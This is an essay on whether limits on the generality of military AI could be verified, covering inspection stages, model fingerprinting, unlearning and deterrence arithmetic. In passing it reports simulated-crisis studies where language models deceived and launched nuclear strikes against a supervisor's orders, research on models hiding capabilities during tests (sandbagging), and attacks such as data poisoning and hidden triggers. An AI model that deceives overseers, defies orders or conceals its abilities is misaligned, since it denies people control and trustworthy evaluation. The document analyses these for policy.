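# Should limits on the generality of military AI give way to restrictions that are easier to verify?

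## What is a narrowness limit on military AI, and what would inspectors have to check?

A narrowness limit is a proposed arms control rule that would let militaries field narrow artificial intelligence (AI) systems but not general-purpose models. Narrow systems can do one task or a small family of related tasks, while general-purpose models can do many unrelated tasks, including some that nobody built them for. Armed forces use AI to recognise objects in images, steer vehicles, sort intelligence and, more recently, help staff officers plan. Many of these systems are narrow, but others build on general-purpose models. The ban on general-purpose models might cover everything a military does or only some roles.

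Arms control agreements have a mixed record. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* reviews agreements since the nineteenth century and finds that success depends on whether states want restraint, which they want less the more useful the weapon is, and on whether restraint is feasible. Restraint is feasible only if there is a clear line between what is allowed and what is banned, states are able to comply, they can check each other's compliance, and few enough parties are involved. A narrowness limit has difficulty meeting several of these conditions, starting with the clear line.

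### Narrow and general AI

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) offers a workable distinction between narrow and general-purpose systems. Developers train a narrow system for a particular task or small set of tasks and must retrain it for a new one. A general-purpose system handles a wide range of tasks, including many it wasn't trained for, and can learn new ones while it runs.

An image classifier on a drone might be built to recognise one class of vehicle, such as mobile missile launchers. Engineers show it thousands of labelled photographs and adjust its weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) until it gives the right label a high probability. It can only estimate how likely each label is for a given picture. A route planner for supply convoys is somewhat more general. It has to handle unfamiliar maps, several kinds of truck, fuel, broken bridges and reports of ambushes,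 but it only produces routes. A language-model agent that plans operations is much more general. It is built on a model that learned to predict text, and the model acquired many different abilities because predicting text well requires them. Its builders then connect it to tools for searching, editing documents and running programs. The same agent can draft a plan for an air operation, write software or summarise intercepted calls without any change to its weights.

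A classifier that recognizes one launcher could be widened to recognize all military vehicles, then every object in a photograph, and then to answer questions about the photograph in sentences. Most people would call the final system general, but no single step clearly marks the border between narrow and general. The classifications in Aguirre's table of examples are also debatable. He lists the voice assistants Siri and Alexa as narrow systems, and MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned a range of board and video games, as general-purpose.

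Generality is also separate from autonomy, though people often confuse the two. A munition that circles over a battlefield and attacks whatever its classifier picks out is narrow but highly autonomous, while a general chatbot that only advises a commander has barely any autonomy.

### Why some people want military AI kept narrow, and why militaries may not

The first reason is predictability. A top chess program makes moves that no human could foresee, but as Aguirre points out, it does nothing except play chess. With a general-purpose model, even the range of things it can do is uncertain. GPT-4's developers trained it to produce text and then found abilities they had neither predicted nor intended. This uncertainty makes such models harder for a military to test. Testers can draw up a sensible list of trials for a convoy planner because they know what kinds of things it can do, but they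 would not know when the list was complete for an agent that might do almost anything at a keyboard.

Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, is more worried about losing control of AI altogether. He argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system, and that keeping any one of them low removes much of it. A narrowness limit would do this by keeping generality low, but his recommendation is looser. His "Tool AI" category includes general-purpose models of roughly human competence, provided that people keep guaranteed control of them, and he relies mainly on caps on computing power and strict liability for developers. Advocates of a narrowness limit can therefore use his reasoning but can't really claim that he endorses their proposal.

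In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) draw on security engineering to object to the use of commercial foundation models (their term for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT) in military intelligence, surveillance and targeting. An adversary can craft inputs that bypass such a model's restrictions, plant poisoned text on websites that developers will later scrape for training data, or hide a trigger that changes the model's behaviour. The military also cannot trace what went into the model. Safety-critical engineering requires a record of every component, but a commercial model is built from web-scale data and the judgements of human raters whom the buyer cannot identify.

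Khlaaf and colleagues add that models tailored to a specific military purpose do better at their task. This is probably the part of their case most likely to become outdated, since it relies partly on a 2023 magazine article about small language models, and general models have improved a great deal since then. Their remedy, insulating military AI from commercial models, also restricts where a model comes from more than how broad it is. An army could meet much of their objection by training its own general model from scratch, although they doubt that this would fix the inaccuracies or stop attackers from reconstructing training data from the model's answers.

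Evidence about general models in command roles comes mostly from simulated crises. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reviews two sets of these experiments. In the first, by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, five off-the-shelf language models played national decision-makers with options ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack, while another model worked out the consequences. All five showed statistically significant escalation early on. Peaceful moves still outnumbered violent ones, but most of the models escalated to violence or nuclear attack in rare cases. In the second, Xu and colleagues in 2025 tested twelve newer models and saw unprompted deception and nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Better reasoning ability did not help. Both sets were role-playing exercises with models that are now dated, and they bear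 only loosely on a model that drafts supply tables. They do illustrate a kind of failure that a vehicle classifier cannot have, because it cannot choose to start a war.

A narrow system can still help kill the wrong people. Khlaaf and colleagues connect three Israeli targeting systems, Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, with a heavy civilian death toll in Gaza. None of the three is a foundation model, so a narrowness limit would quite possibly have allowed them all.

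General systems appeal to militaries because war keeps producing tasks nobody planned for. A narrow system may need new data and training whenever the enemy repaints its launchers or builds a better decoy. Staff work is even more varied. The US Department of Defense built its strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a scheme to connect all the services' sensors and commanders, around the functions "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI belongs mainly to "make sense", which turns information from every domain into something a commander can decide on. A set of single-purpose tools looks poorly suited to that. Fujimoto and Benz fear where this leads, but they concede that refusing the machine may look irresponsible to officers who compare a human staff with a faster and possibly cheaper system. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, expects AI to exceed human cognition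 within a decade or less and to totally disrupt strategic thought. An officer who shares that forecast has little reason to give up general systems on a promise that a rival will do the same. These arguments rest largely on incentives and engineering judgement, and a head-to-head trial of general and narrow systems on the same military job would be better evidence.

Contractors have meanwhile formed partnerships with developers of general-purpose models. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, a 2026 article, lists the drone maker Anduril as working with OpenAI, the data-analysis firm Palantir with Microsoft, and Lockheed Martin with Meta. Fujimoto and Benz cite 2024 announcements of such partnerships and infer that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, will likely augment existing military tools, some of which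 already assign tasks to drones and propose "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Khlaaf and colleagues record sales pitches from about the same period, including one from the contractor Primer Technologies for a platform that writes targeting reports from open-source intelligence. However, the US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, advised against commercial models for operational use.

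Announcements and pitches are weak evidence of what units in the field run. They still matter for the prospects of a ban, because Lamberth and Scharre find that states may give up a weapon more easily before their forces rely on it.

### What checking involves

If two rivals agreed to a narrowness limit anyway, each would want to know whether the other was keeping it. Verification is any process by which one state judges whether another is keeping an agreement. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call a state the "prover" when it tries to show its own compliance and the "verifier" when it checks another state's. In a mutual agreement, each state has both roles.

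A verifier can do some checking without the other side's help, through satellite images or espionage. This unilateral monitoring works best on things that are large and hard to hide, and the breadth of an AI model is neither. Lamberth and Scharre remark that a "smart" weapon may look just like a "dumb" one of the same kind, since the difference is in the software. A narrowness limit would therefore depend heavily on cooperative verification, in which the prover admits inspectors or hands over records.

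The United States and the Soviet Union solved a similar problem by cooperating. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 required the Soviet Union to give up its SS-20 missile but let it keep the SS-25, which looked very much like it from outside. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI offers no comparable physical measurement that experts on both sides could agree on.

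Access that lets a verifier confirm compliance may also reveal secrets that the verifier could exploit, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared that they would expose the apparatus that protected his regime. The trade-off is especially severe for weapons because, according to Harack and colleagues, an adversary can in theory use nearly any detail of a design to devise countermeasures. For example, an inspector who can run the launcher classifier on test pictures to confirm that it recognises only launchers can also find out which camouflage defeats it.

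A narrowness limit also requires a state to prove an absence. A state can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but to prove compliance it must show that its military has no general models, including in buildings the inspectors did not visit.

Harack and colleagues divide the life of an AI-enabled device into three stages: developing the model, pairing it with the hardware, and activating it in use. The inspector's job is different at each stage.

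During development, when engineers train and test the model, the prover could show the verifier its training plan (the data, algorithm, settings and starting weights). This stage probably offers the clearest evidence of narrowness, since a model that has seen only labelled photographs of vehicles has had no chance to learn how to write an operations order. The starting weights matter as much as the data. Khlaaf and colleagues describe AI companies fine-tuning commercial models for military clients, which means training an existing general model further on military data. The product may look like a specialist but keep much of its former breadth. Harack and colleagues mention a check that would help. The prover declares a verifiable source of random numbers, and the verifier compares the model's first snapshot with it to confirm that training started from scratch. The verifier would also need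 evidence that the declared training produced the model being inspected, but small variations in how chips compute make it hard to repeat the training exactly. An army may also be unwilling to show anyone its photographs.

Pairing is the step in which technicians load the model into a device, such as a drone. The verifier has to know that the loaded model is the one it examined. In the least speculative method that Harack and colleagues offer, both sides watch the loading, and the device encrypts the model with a key unique to its hardware. The verifier then records a fingerprint, a short code that identifies the loaded model without revealing it. Inspectors could later select devices and compare their fingerprints with the recorded ones.

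Once activated, the device operates far from any inspector. It could keep a log and issue cryptographic commitments to it, which are short codes that let the owner prove later that nobody has altered the log since. A neutral body might examine the log after a delay, perhaps once a war is over. Harack and colleagues are unsure whether devices on long missions could store that much data.

Whatever inspectors check, a military can load different software the night after they leave, which Lamberth and Scharre note is far quicker than building another missile. To address this software update problem, engineers could put the approved program in read-only memory or a purpose-built chip, but modern forces depend on frequent updates. A monitoring device could alert inspectors to any change, but then a harmless update just before a crisis might look like cheating. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability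 of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" even after five years of serious effort. Their reasons are as much political as technical, since several of the checks look possible but it is unclear whether states would accept them.

### Three ways to write the rule

How much of this apparatus inspectors would need depends on how the limit is worded. Existing diplomacy on AI-enabled weapons offers little to copy. According to Harack and colleagues, recent discussions focus on whether a responsible chain of human command stays in charge, and states mostly apply their own reading of the rules through their own internal systems, with minimal visibility for anyone else. A narrowness limit would need a test of how general a system is and a way to apply that test in another state's arsenal.

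**A ban on general models in weapons** would require inspectors to establish which objects count as weapons, which model each one carries, that the model is narrow, and that it stays in place. An advantage of this version is that a device's physical limits can serve as evidence. Harack and colleagues suggest that the party being inspected could show that a device lacks the computing power, memory or electricity for full autonomy, and the same reasoning could show that a small munition can't run a large general model. This evidence becomes weaker as developers fit more ability into smaller models. Inspectors would also have to rule out a radio link to a general model in a distant data centre, although a weapon that depends on such a link has less range and is easier to jam. The larger drawback is that a planning agent at headquarters is not a weapon on most readings, so the ban would miss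 the systems that escalated in the simulated crises.

**A ban in named functions.** States could instead list activities, such as selecting targets, planning operations or handling nuclear command, and allow only narrow systems in them. This would cover AI used in headquarters. It would also require inspectors to establish what people use a model for, which they can't learn by examining the model, because the same weights can summarise maintenance reports and rank targets. Inspectors would need a complete list of the systems that serve each function, the identity of the model in each, and some assurance that no officer types a general chatbot's answers into the targeting system. Lamberth and Scharre doubt that an adversary could observe restrictions on AI in nuclear command and control at all, so the evidence would have to come from the inspected state's own records of its most secret work.

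**A ceiling on measured generality.** The third option replaces lists of weapons and functions with a test score. Every military model would take an agreed set of tests on unrelated tasks, and any model that scored above a threshold would be illegal. This rule is simple, and Lamberth and Scharre count simplicity among the things that help an agreement hold. But the inspector would have to know that the prover had declared all its models, that the model under test was the one in service, and that it was not underperforming on purpose. Aguirre describes how developers already link several models and ordinary software into composite systems that can do far more than a single model. The tests would therefore have to cover assembled systems as well, but a prover might pass with a set of narrow parts and assemble them into something general after the inspection.

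## Can inspectors tell a narrow military system from a general one?

Even two states that both meant to comply with a narrowness limit would want evidence of each other's compliance, and critics doubt on technical grounds that anyone can supply it. States have no agreed measure of generality, so they can't tell inspectors exactly what to look for. If they agreed on one, each state would still have to show that its systems lack an open-ended list of abilities, and neither tests nor studies of a model's internals are good at showing that. A convincing result would also apply only to the copy the inspectors examined, which technicians could replace afterwards.

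### There is no unit of generality

Generality has no unit of measurement, whereas a treaty can define a banned missile by its range in kilometres and both sides will measure roughly the same number. Negotiators could count the tasks that a system performs, but the total would depend on whether, for example, translating from Russian and from Ukrainian counts as one task or two. They could use a set of tests instead, but then they would argue over which tests to include. Fujimoto and Benz accept that there may never be perfectly precise definitions of prohibited capabilities. They want states to start the discussion anyway, partly because it might discourage militaries from rushing into weapons that nobody could verify.

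Gaps in definitions have undone agreements before. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), another paper by Lamberth and Scharre, published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the example of poison gas. Delegates at The Hague in 1899 banned projectiles filled with gas but overlooked gas in canisters, and Germany exploited the loophole early in the First World War. The paper also finds that bans on new weapons do better when they address what a weapon is for, like the ban on lasers intended to blind people, than when they fix technical details that may change. A ban on AI systems "intended" for general use would survive technical change, but it would be hard to verify because inspectors would have to establish what procurement officials intended.

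Most disputes would be about systems near the limit on generality. The limit would also encourage both sides to build more of these systems, since one just under it would be legal and more useful than a very narrow one.

### Many narrow systems start out general

Engineers often don't build narrow systems to be narrow from the start, which makes inspectors' work harder. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) observe that the best systems in any field are now general ones, and that developers usually make a specialized system by fine-tuning a general model.

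Their experiments suggest one reason. They trained small neural networks on a puzzle about strings of ones and zeros. In the easy versions, a network had to say whether four particular digits contained an odd number of ones. In the hard version, it had to do the same for all sixteen digits from four easy versions. Of 40 networks that practised the easy and hard versions side by side, 27 learned the hard one within two billion examples. None of the 40 networks that practised only the hard version did. The networks that succeeded probably used the easy skills as building blocks.

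If real skills depend on each other in this way, a military may have to train a model broadly to get even one narrow skill. But Michaud and colleagues call their puzzle fairly contrived, and they point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad body of text. A launcher classifier probably doesn't either. A planning tool that has to read orders and situation reports is more likely to need broad training.

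Engineers could also train a model broadly and then cut it down. Michaud and colleagues tried this by pruning, which means deleting the neurons that matter least to the skill they wanted to keep. A little extra training could often bring back part of the skill they had tried to remove, because the network had stored the two skills in overlapping sets of neurons, though how much came back varied between networks. Pruning removed the unwanted skill robustly when they first retrained the network with a penalty that pushed the weights of whole neurons towards zero. So engineers can make a broad network narrow, at least in a toy example, but an inspector would have to tell whether they had removed the unwanted skill thoroughly or only superficially.

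### What tests miss

Harack and colleagues write that because it is hard to prove something doesn't exist, verifiers usually focus on what the inspected party has declared, search separately for omissions, and track any input whose total supply they know. Tracking supply works better for chips than for models, because anyone who has a model's weights can easily copy them.

Tests on declared models record only what a model did under one set-up. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a claim about a model's abilities means little without an account of how the testers drew them out. It cites 2024 work by METR, which measures AI capabilities, showing that on some agent tasks the way testers drew out a model's abilities affected results much more than the version of the model did. An inspector who asked a planning agent plain questions, without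 connecting it to its usual tools, could easily underestimate it.

A prover, or even the model itself, might also conceal abilities during a test. Researchers have deliberately suppressed abilities in models and measured how much of them different tests recover. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), the same model scored zero with one method and about 61 per cent with another. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a technique that worked well on models suppressed in one way but recovered nothing from models suppressed in another. In both cases, an inspector using the wrong method would have reported that the ability was absent.

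Other experiments test unlearning, in which developers try to remove knowledge from a finished model. A military that narrowed a general model to comply with a limit would be doing something similar. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) tested several removal methods on hazardous biological knowledge. The researchers undid every one, and fine-tuning was especially effective. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), only 200 steps of further training restored nearly all of the removed test performance. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that models treated with two removal methods regained about 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy after modest retraining.

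Methods for removing knowledge from a model may well keep improving, however. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) tests an addition to existing methods that left less knowledge to recover. The advantage held among models that had scored almost the same before the attack, so it doesn't simply reflect a different starting point.

These figures are the closest thing here to a missed-detection rate for a narrowness inspection, but they are not a close substitute. The experiments mostly used fairly small language models, and the researchers knew which ability they were trying to recover, while an inspector would often have to guess. A more direct trial would give inspectors a mixed batch of systems, some narrow from the start and some cut down from general models, and count how many of each kind they misjudged.

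### What neutron detectors could do that AI inspectors can't

Fujimoto and Benz, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, argue that arms control has reduced catastrophic risks in the past but is not ready for military AI. They want AI researchers to take a leading role in developing the verification methods and definitions it lacks. They mainly contrast military AI with missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, where inspectors used neutron measurements to tell the SS-20 from the SS-25.

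The radiation detectors worked without much disruption to the missile forces. Trained people on either side could check the reading against an objective standard, and the Soviet Union could not have changed the reading by loading new software. The method also seems to have protected secrets fairly well, since Harack and colleagues mention the INF equipment as a possible model for inspecting AI-enabled weapons without exposing their designs.

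An inspector could read every weight in a neural network and still not know what the network can do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are trying to break neural networks into components that people can understand, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods can't yet provide conclusive evidence that AI experts everywhere would accept. Part of the difficulty, Michaud and colleagues explain, is that a single neuron often responds to many unrelated inputs, and researchers have found that most of the features they can identify extend across a large part of the network. An inspector therefore can't point to an empty region of the model and conclude that the model can't write software.

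Measurements of a model's internals can still provide clues about whether removed knowledge will return. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* measured how much unlearning had changed the structure of each of 11 models. The size of the change correlated moderately (0.65) with how much knowledge came back under retraining, so it gave researchers information that an ordinary test score did not. The paper warns against treating a large change as proof that the removal will last. Eleven models is also a small sample, and a treaty would need a method that works on models built by people who may not want it to succeed.

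Part of Fujimoto and Benz's argument supports the case for a narrowness limit. They say nobody can currently verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. A launcher classifier makes no such decisions. If a state could confirm that its rival used only narrow systems in command roles, it would not have to predict how a general model would behave in a crisis. Confirming narrowness is probably easier than predicting that behavior, since it concerns what a model can do rather than what it would choose to do.

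Telling a narrow military system from a general one is still hard. Fujimoto and Benz point to the Biological Weapons Convention as a discouraging precedent, since it has no formal verification regime after decades of negotiation. They say this is because many different governments and companies are involved, research skills have spread worldwide, and most biological research has both civilian and military uses. All of these factors apply to AI as well. Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be even harder to verify because software is intangible, developers change it quickly, and its supply chains are complex.

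### Is the inspected model the one in the weapon?

Harack and colleagues point out that even after inspectors are satisfied that a model is narrow, the prover must show that this same model is the one in the device. The prover could use training records and tests to show that the model is narrow. Showing that it is the one in the device requires new hardware, and every method that Harack and colleagues consider for this is speculative to some degree. The least speculative is supervised loading, in which the verifier confirms that the loaded model's fingerprint matches that of the approved model before the device encrypts the model with its own key. The verifier also records a fingerprint for later comparison. The key might come from tiny physical irregularities in the hardware, which nobody can copy. Inspectors could later check both devices in service and battlefield wreckage.

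The encryption protects the prover if the verifier's forces capture the device. They should be unable to read the model, because damage or a loss of power would destroy the key. The fingerprint protects the verifier, since a different model would produce a different fingerprint. Harack and colleagues know of no existing hardware or facility that could do all this. They call its feasibility very uncertain, though on an optimistic view they think several years of focused work might be enough. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes secure hardware for proving how an AI system is set up, also treats putting such hardware in drones as one of the more speculative applications.

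Frequent updates would make the scheme harder to run. It suits a weapon that keeps the model installed at the factory. Each time an army installs a new version, the recorded fingerprint no longer applies and the device has to go through supervised loading again. A hypothetical army that updated each of its 10,000 drones monthly would need 120,000 supervised loadings a year, or about 330 a day. The visits would also reveal how many drones the army had and when it was updating them.

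Harack and colleagues describe a stricter design that would burn out fuses inside the device after a model is loaded, so that nobody could install another. An army at war would probably refuse to give up updates, and military buyers may also want to be able to change models. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026), a conceptual paper with no experiments, favours systems in which a state can replace one supplier's model with another's, and suggests studying whether procurement standards should require this. Such a system is convenient for the buyer, but it would let the state replace a model soon after an inspector had approved it.

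An update could even broaden a model by accident. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that further training on harmless data can bring back content that developers had removed. An army that retrained a cut-down model on pictures of new camouflage might in principle unintentionally restore some of its other abilities. As a partial remedy, *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* suggests that a developer that keeps control of the model can repeat the removal with little compute after each round of training. The verifier would then have to check that the developer had done so every time. CNAS concludes that even if states accept intrusive inspections, these will remain a weak solution unless states overcome the problem of quick changes after inspectors leave.

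A correct fingerprint would also not rule out a link to a general model somewhere else. Jamming makes such links less reliable for weapons, although Harack and colleagues note that some remotely piloted weapons avoid it by using a fibre-optic cable. Jamming is no obstacle at a headquarters, where computers already share a wired network. Convoy-planning software that only draws routes could pass them to a general agent in the next room, and an inspection of the software would not reveal this.

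### How experts rate the prospects

Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. By contrast, their rating for rules on computations in data centres goes from "no" to "yes" over the same five years.

Data centres stay in one place and have room for extra equipment that records what the chips are doing. Both sides could then examine the records in a neutral facility, using software that checks for violations without showing either side the other's secrets. A drone moves around, has little computing power to spare for such checks, and has a more sensitive design. This is why Harack and colleagues expect five years of work to achieve much more for data centres than for drones.

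The ratings are expert judgements, not measurements. Harack and colleagues based them on a literature review and informal discussions across several disciplines, and call them approximate. The labels also don't form a clear scale. Read literally, they imply that weapons are easier to verify than data centres today but harder five years from now. Harack and colleagues also made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including rapid improvement in algorithms and treaties that cover very sensitive military uses. An agreement about less sensitive systems might therefore be easier to verify than the ratings suggest.

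The weapons rating also covers many possible rules, and a narrowness limit would probably be among the harder ones to check. Harack and colleagues think that states could already inspect some physical limits on a device, such as whether its AI can access the firing mechanism, if they were willing to reveal enough of the design. They find only speculative ways to prove that the device runs a compliant model. Planning software might be easier to check, because much of it can run on servers and the data-centre rating may be more relevant to it. The obstacle would be persuading an army to put monitoring equipment in its own headquarters.

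### Evidence that falls short of proof

Defenders of a narrowness limit can concede most of this and reply that inspectors only need to notice when a declaration looks wrong, not prove that a system is narrow. Several kinds of evidence could help, and falsifying all of them consistently would take a lot of care.

Inspectors could start with documents. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that states might define some limits on military models through their training data, for example by restricting the use of weapons data, although small models may often be enough for narrow military uses. Inspectors checking for narrowness would look mainly for data that is too broad. A team claiming to build a launcher classifier has no obvious reason to buy a huge collection of web text or a licence to fine-tune a frontier model.

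Supply records and hardware offer similar clues. A small drone with far more memory than its declared classifier needs would warrant closer inspection. Proof that the hardware is too weak to run a general model would be stronger evidence, but it belongs with limits on computing power. Engineers are another source, since they usually know what they are building, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes whistleblower programmes as widely applicable. Harack and colleagues add that intelligence work, repeat inspections and captured devices might expose changes made to a weapon's hardware after an inspection. These methods would be less useful for detecting a change whose only trace is a different file in memory, unless the device kept a record of it.

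Repeated tests could also catch more than the failures of individual tests suggest. An inspector who used both methods would have caught the model that scored zero under one and about 61 per cent under the other. Inspectors would do best to combine methods that fail in different ways and to keep their choice of methods secret until the day of the test.

The experiments on unlearning suggest a new test. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to restore an ability that a developer claims to have removed, and compare the result with a reference model trained without the relevant data. If the model regains the ability more easily than the reference model learns it, some of the ability probably remained. Michaud and colleagues used the same reasoning when they retrained their pruned networks too briefly for them to learn the skill from scratch.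 An inspector could similarly take a model declared to be narrow and briefly train it on unrelated tasks. If the model learned them unusually fast, it probably began as a general one.

Better removal methods would make a cut-down model harder to recognise with this test, although they might also leave it with less hidden breadth. Some models in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* appeared to resist retraining only because the removal had damaged their general performance, so inspectors would also have to confirm that the model still did its declared job. The test also requires access to the weights. Harack and colleagues propose doing sensitive checks of this kind in a neutral data centre, where neither side could take anything out without the other's consent. They think construction could plausibly begin soon, but say the data centre raises security problems with no publicly known robust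 solution.

Most of these warning signs have innocent explanations. An army might install extra memory to leave room for later updates, or buy a general model for its payroll office. A classifier fine-tuned from a general vision model might learn new tasks quickly even though the army uses it only to find launchers. Inspectors who followed up every warning sign would accuse some compliant states, and those states could often clear themselves only by revealing more about their weapons.

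## Can verification that misses some violations still deter them?

Most train passengers buy a ticket even though inspectors check only some carriages, because the fine is much larger than the fare. Defenders of a narrowness limit hope that arms inspections could work the same way. Inspectors who can't prove that a military's AI systems are narrow might still find a general one often enough to deter cheating. Whether they succeed depends on how much a state gains by cheating, how soon the other side finds out, and how much the state then loses.

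### How much detection is enough?

Consider a state deciding whether to put a general-purpose model secretly into a role that an agreement reserves for narrow systems. Let compliance be worth zero. Let G be what the state gains if nobody discovers the cheating, and L what it loses if inspectors discover it early enough to cancel the gain. If the chance of discovery is p, cheating is worth on average

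(1 − p)G − pL.

Cheating stops paying when this is zero or less, which means that

p ≥ G/(G + L).

With G at 10 and L at 30, inspectors need a 25 per cent chance of discovering a violation to deter it. Three independent checks that each have a 10 per cent chance of success are enough, since their combined chance is 27 per cent. An agreement could therefore hold even if its inspections miss most violations, which is the best reason to take imperfect verification seriously.

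If G is 100 and L is still 30, the required chance of detection rises to about 77 per cent, which takes fourteen of the same checks. The checks also have to be independent. If one trick, such as training a model to underperform in tests, defeats all fourteen, running them all is little better than running one.

All this assumes that discovery cancels the gain. But a state that has already used its general model to win a battle keeps the victory even if inspectors prove the violation a month later. Cheating is then worth G − pL, so it is deterred only when pL is at least G. When G is 10, this raises the required chance of discovery from a quarter to a third, which takes four checks instead of three. When G is 100, deterrence is impossible, because a state certain to be caught would lose 30 and still be 70 better off.

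In practice some discoveries would come in time and others too late. If a fraction t of them come in time, the required chance of discovery is G/(L + tG). With G at 100 and L at 30, even inspectors who eventually discovered every violation would have to discover at least 70 per cent of them in time. If the share were lower, more inspections at the same speed would not be enough to deter violations.

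Nobody has measured G or L for military AI, and neither is likely to stay constant. In peacetime, a government may gain little from a better planning tool and have good reason to avoid sanctions and lost trade. Just before a war, the tool may be worth a great deal, and a government that expects to fight has less to fear from sanctions. An agreement could therefore deter cheating for years and then fail just before a war, when it is most needed.

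L also depends on how other governments respond to a discovery, and their record is mixed. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reviews several cases. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and United Nations sanctions and years of negotiation followed before Iran accepted new limits in 2015. Syria used chemical weapons and lost some of its rights under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Russia openly suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, after refusing inspections, and the United States responded with measures that included revoking Russian inspectors' visas. The penalty was weak in the Russian case, even though discovery was certain.

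To deter violations, compliance must also bring a reward. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran faced these sanctions even though inspectors' reports showed that it at first continued to comply.

### Why speed matters so much

Some arms agreements have worked without inspections because cheating took years. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) discusses the great powers' naval treaties between the world wars. Battleships were enormous and took years to finish, and shipyards built them mostly in the open. If spies had a 10 per cent chance each month of noticing an illegal battleship, they would have about a 92 per cent chance of doing so within two years. The other navies would still have time to respond.

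Software allows a much faster breakout, which is a move from compliance to a useful violation before the other side can respond. An army could keep a general model on a server where the agreement allows one, perhaps in a payroll office, and load it into a headquarters system in an evening. A monthly inspection, however good, would probably not fall between the decision to cheat and the first use of the model, so inspectors would have close to no chance of discovering the violation in time.

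Defenders can reasonably reply that officers who have never worked with a planning agent may not get much from it on the first day. They have to connect it to their data, practise with it and learn when to distrust it, which could take months and leave traces in exercises, contracts and network records. The reply is weaker where a general model replaces a narrow program behind the same interface. Officers could also get much of their practice in roles where the agreement permits general models.

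Negotiators have sometimes accepted verification that could miss some violations, provided it would reveal militarily significant ones in time for the other side to respond. Between the world wars, spies could not detect a battleship slightly over its permitted tonnage, but Britain's Admiralty was satisfied that "large excess would be readily detected". American officials knew that the Soviet Union could hide some violations from the limited inspections they proposed for the INF Treaty. Coe and Vaynman add that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few secret weapons change the balance less when the state already has many.

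By the same reasoning, a narrowness limit might be easier to enforce if it allowed each side a declared number of general systems, because one extra system would then matter less. However, an insignificant violation could become significant within days, since an army that already has one general model and suitable hardware can copy the model to a thousand machines with little extra work. A second illegal battleship, by contrast, takes about as much work as the first.

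### The cost of false alarms

The calculations so far also assume that inspectors never accuse an innocent state. Suppose instead that they examine 100 systems, of which five violate the limit, and that they detect 60 per cent of violations but wrongly flag 10 per cent of compliant systems. On average they would make 3 correct accusations and 9.5 false ones, so about three in four accusations would be false.

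A fully compliant army with 100 systems would set off ten alarms on average, compared with 12.5 for the army with five violations. Chance alone would often move either total by about three. The other side could therefore learn very little about who is cheating from the number of alarms.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a state that may be punished even if it complies has less reason to comply. If a compliant state faces a chance f of punishment, compliance is worth −fL instead of zero, and the chance of discovery needed to deter a violation becomes (G + fL)/(G + L). With G at 10, L at 30 and f at 10 per cent, the required chance rises from 25 to 32.5 per cent.

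Inspectors could test every flagged system a second time before accusing anyone. If the second test is independent and equally accurate, an average of 1.8 true alarms and 0.95 false ones remain, so about two in three accusations are correct. But the inspectors then catch only 36 per cent of violations, which is enough to deter violations when G is 10 but far too little when G is 100. Each repeat test also requires more access to a system that its owner wants to keep secret.

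### How much access can a state afford to give?

Coe and Vaynman argue that this need for access is the main reason why arms control is rare. Their model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. In each period, the first state can secretly invest in new weapons at a cost k, and the investment succeeds with probability λ. Monitoring exposes the investment with probability τ. The two states save a surplus S by avoiding an arms race or a war, and the monitoring state can use this surplus to reward compliance. It withdraws the reward if it finds cheating. A deal that relies on unilateral monitoring is possible only if

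δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλT − k.

Here T is how much better off the cheater is with the new weapons than it would be if the other side caught and punished it, and δ is the weight states give to the next period. The left side of the inequality is the punishment a cheater should expect, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. The left side includes λ because the model assumes that everyone learns about the new weapons once they work.

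As a rough illustration with invented numbers, we can ignore k, which is small, and set T at five times S. If an investment has a 5 per cent chance of success in each period, monitoring has to expose about 21 per cent of attempts. That share rises to 44 per cent if the chance of success is 10 per cent, and to 100 per cent if it is 20 per cent. Coe and Vaynman derive the general result that faster and more reliable arming requires closer monitoring.

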